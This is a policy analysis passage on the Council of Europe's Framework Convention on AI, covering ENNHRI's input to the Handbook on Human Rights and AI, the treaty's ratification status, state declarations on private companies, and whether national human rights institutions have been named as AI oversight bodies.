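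A guard makes the man leave the supermarket. If his country has chosen full application, it must apply the treaty's principles and remedies to the supermarket's system. If it has chosen "other appropriate measures", it could argue that a voluntary code for retailers is enough, but it would have to report on this to the Conference of the Parties. The man cannot sue the supermarket at the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against states. After trying the national courts, he could bring a case there against his own country for failing to protect his private life. If the police supply the watchlist and direct the supermarket to search for the people on it, the supermarket may be acting on their behalf, in which case the treaty would apply in full.

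The intelligence service starts following him as a suspected foreign agent. His country can exclude this system from the treaty, in which case the treaty requires no risk assessment, documentation or complaint procedure for it. The ECHR still requires the surveillance to have a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and to be necessary in a democratic society. But he may never find out about the match, so he may never bring a case. ENNHRI's proposal would have helped most in this situation, because testing and risk assessment can identify a faulty system even if the person it misidentifies never complains.

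If an army used an AI product for national defence, the Framework Convention would not apply at all, though the ECHR still could. If an intelligence service in Canada or Japan made a mistake using the same product, the person affected would have the protection of the ICCPR but could not take the case to the European Court of Human Rights.

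## Adoption, signature and ratification

The Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024, but by December 2026 it still had too few ratifications to enter into force. The man misidentified by the face recognition product therefore could not yet rely on it against any of the product's three users. Meanwhile, ENNHRI worked on the Council of Europe's guidance for officials.

### Reactions to the adopted text

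No known ENNHRI statement addresses the treaty's adoption or opening for signature, or calls on states to ratify it. Better World Info, a third-party directory, lists three ENNHRI titles on the treaty, though its selection may be incomplete. Two of them, the submission on the zero draft and the joint statement with Equinet, date from the negotiations. The third is the undated article on how the convention "can safeguard human rights". Its title sounds hopeful, but ENNHRI may have published it before the text was final.

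ENNHRI's last known position before adoption was its May 2024 call for governments to support PACE's amendments. This does not establish whether it wanted states to ratify the treaty, because an organisation can find a treaty weak and still want states to join it. Equinet (2024), for example, in its observations of 14 March 2024, at the end of the negotiations, regretted "critical elements, already agreed upon", but remained convinced that a binding framework had "important added value". ENNHRI may have agreed, but Equinet issued these observations alone.

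The Conference of INGOs (CINGO) responded to the adoption through its representative ECNL, a group that works on civil society law. ECNL's *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (6 June 2024) criticises the treaty's "significant flaws" and likens it to an empty eggshell. ECNL wrote that it could not "fully rejoice".

### ENNHRI's comments on the Handbook

The Committee of Ministers asked its Steering Committee for Human Rights to work on AI, and the steering committee set up a group to draft the Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and AI*. According to the Handbook, the group met five times between September 2024 and October 2025. The Handbook explains to officials how the ECHR and the European Social Charter, which covers social and economic rights, may apply to AI. It cannot add duties to the Framework Convention, but a ministry deciding who should oversee AI might well consult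 it.

Participants disagreed about how far the Handbook should go. In the Council of Europe's February 2025 compilation, CINGO quoted a working document under which the Handbook could go "further than the Framework Convention had done", and urged the group to do so. Germany wanted a neutral description of the treaty's scope and warned against implying that the treaty's substantive provisions lagged behind the ECHR.

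ENNHRI's main amendment concerned a sentence on how states should protect people from AI-related harm. The first draft recommended laws, resources and "establishing, for example, oversight mechanisms". It did not specify which bodies should do this work or whether they should be independent of the government. ENNHRI rewrote the end of the sentence, and the second draft used ENNHRI's wording almost unchanged.

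| Text | Who should oversee AI | Independence | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Unspecified "oversight mechanisms" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| ENNHRI's proposal, February 2025 | National human rights structures, such as NHRIs | "independent oversight mechanisms" | "effective cooperation" with other national human rights structures |
| Second draft, March 2025 | As ENNHRI proposed | As ENNHRI proposed | As ENNHRI proposed |

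The match is too close to be a coincidence. In the Council of Europe's March compilation, ENNHRI "welcomes this recommendation", which suggests that the drafters had adopted the wording by then. They also softened the sentence before the recommendation, changing the claim that ensuring people can enjoy their rights "involves" adequate resources and working procedures in the first draft to "may involve" in the second.

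ENNHRI favoured choosing NHRIs because they have a broad human rights mandate, must be independent under the Paris Principles, and help to implement the ECHR and the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. ENNHRI cited a 2023 statement by the Commissioner for Human Rights in support, and noted that several NHRIs already had a role under the EU's AI Act.

These are good reasons to trust an NHRI's judgement about rights, but they are little evidence that it can inspect software. An NHRI that took on AI oversight without new staff would also have less time for its other work. A state could reasonably leave technical inspection to its data protection authority and require that authority to consult the NHRI. ENNHRI partly addressed the capacity problem in its comments. In February it stressed that states need to provide resources, and in March it asked for NHRIs to have adequate resources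 and full "formal and functional independence".

ENNHRI cited Article 26 of the treaty as the basis for independent oversight and for cooperation with existing human rights structures. It relied on Recommendation CM/Rec(2021)1 for the further requirement that oversight bodies be "fully independent". The recommendation was the better authority for this requirement because the treaty's Explanatory Report allows oversight functions to be placed within a government department.

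The amendment did not mention powers, the main concern of ENNHRI and Equinet's joint statement (2023). A state could follow the new Handbook sentence by designating its NHRI as the oversight body without giving it authority to investigate an AI system or rule on a complaint, which would leave it ineffective. ENNHRI may have judged that a drafting group of governments would not accept a list of powers, or that a general guide was the wrong place for one.

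ENNHRI had also pointed out the *Glukhin* judgment on face recognition, and this correction seems to have had an effect. The second draft cited the case in a footnote, discussed it in a section on law enforcement, and said only that the Court had not yet "directly" addressed AI. ENNHRI then asked for a fuller explanation of the "chilling effect", in which people may stay away from protests for fear that the police will identify them.

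The law enforcement section also covered intelligence services and national security operations. In February, CINGO had complained that the first draft left out law enforcement and national security, which the group's original outline had included. The Handbook could cover these areas because it is mainly about the ECHR, which has no general exemption for national security. But it could not restore the treaty duties, such as risk assessment, that ENNHRI had wanted security agencies to follow.

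The March text was not final, and it is unconfirmed whether ENNHRI's wording survived the remaining meetings. The Council of Europe published its *Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* in April 2026. Ombudsman Malta's *Council of Europe publishes manual on human rights and artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the handbook's main focus as the use of AI in public administration. In the handbook's published introduction, the Council of Europe tells member states to align their AI frameworks with the ECHR and the Charter, including in areas that the Framework Convention does not cover. This supports ENNHRI's general view that human rights law applies to security agencies, but it does not settle who should oversee them.

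### Signatures and ratifications

In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification for the convention. Ten signed on the first day, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania signed most recently, on 15 June 2026. The Council of Europe's AI news page listed no further signatures or ratifications by late November.

| Group | Signatories | Ratifications |
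|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members outside the EU (15) | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | None |
| European Union (1) | European Union | 15 May 2026 |
| Other states (5) | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | None |

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. If four more signatories, three of them Council of Europe members, ratified on 15 December 2026, the waiting period would end on 15 March 2027 and the treaty would enter into force on 1 April.

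The EU ratified the convention about twenty months after signing it. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), dated 3 June, set out the treaty text and draft declarations. The European Parliament consented to the treaty on 11 March 2026, and EU governments approved its conclusion on 21 April in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). According to the Council of Europe (2026), the EU ratified it on 15 May during the Committee of Ministers' session in Chișinău.

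The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. None of the EU's 27 members has signed separately. EU law makes agreements concluded by the EU binding on its members, so they may see no need to sign. The three ratifications will therefore probably have to come from the 15 countries in the table's first row. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye are the only Council of Europe members outside the EU that have not signed.

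The United States, Canada and Japan all signed, and they might not have signed a treaty that fully covered companies and security agencies. This offers some support to the governments that wanted flexible wording on both, a compromise ENNHRI had opposed. But signing creates only a general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Until the treaty enters into force, its protections are not binding, the Conference of the Parties cannot begin its work, and no state has to report on what it has done.

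Some practical work has gone ahead although the treaty is not yet in force. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) records that CAI's successor, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies, first met on 15–17 April 2026. In October the committee adopted two further parts of HUDERIA, the risk and impact assessment method that CAI had developed. One covers how to involve stakeholders. In November, local and regional authorities from 18 European countries attended a training event on the method in Paris. Until the treaty enters into force, a city could use HUDERIA to find problems in a benefits system, but residents would have no right under the treaty to complain about the system.

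### Declarations on private companies

Three signatories have declared how they will treat companies under Article 3. Norway's declaration comes closest to what ENNHRI wanted, because it applies Chapters II to VI to private actors without further qualification. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" instead and did not specify them.

The EU also declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU, but it will do so by implementing the AI Act. Most of the Act's detailed duties concern systems it classes as high-risk, so a company whose system falls outside that class may have few specific duties, even if the system affects someone's rights. The declaration adds that other EU law may help to implement the treaty, and data protection law in particular could fill some of this gap.

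The other 18 signatories can still choose how to apply the treaty to companies when they ratify it. Thirteen of them are Council of Europe members, which PACE urged to apply the treaty fully to companies. National institutions in those countries can therefore still argue for Norway's approach without needing to reopen the treaty.

### Have states named NHRIs as oversight bodies?

There is no public sign that any signatory has named an NHRI as an oversight body under Article 26. The declarations by the EU, Norway and Ukraine do not mention oversight bodies. This is not conclusive, because a state could choose a body in national law without making a declaration. Article 26 also does not yet require any signatory to choose one.

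NHRIs have made more progress under the EU's AI Act. Article 77 of the Act required EU countries to identify the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) describes the naming of NHRIs under this article as an important change since its previous update. The named bodies can request documentation about high-risk systems, and if this does not show whether a breach has occurred, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests. The authority, not the NHRI, enforces the Act against companies.

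ENNHRI had cited these designations as a precedent in its Handbook comments. The designations show that governments are willing to give NHRIs a formal role in AI, but the role is smaller than the one ENNHRI and Equinet had asked for in 2023. It may also be the main role that NHRIs in EU countries get under the treaty, because the proposed decision on ratification, reproduced by EU Monitor, said the EU would implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law.

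ENNHRI has been helping its members with work under the Act. The Council of Europe's *CAI Chair participates in ENNHRI webinar on Fundamental Rights and Impact Assessments* (2025) reports on an ENNHRI webinar on 10 April 2025 about the assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out. Participants discussed how NHRIs could help make these assessments meaningful. The Ombudsman of Latvia's *Anete Ilves, Advisor to the Ombudsman on international law and artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that ENNHRI's working group on AI elected Ilves, who is from an EU country, as its new chair on 26 May 2026, eleven days after the EU ratified the treaty.

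The United Kingdom and Ukraine are outside the EU, so the AI Act gives their NHRIs no such role. The part these NHRIs play in overseeing AI under the treaty will depend on what their governments decide when they ratify it.
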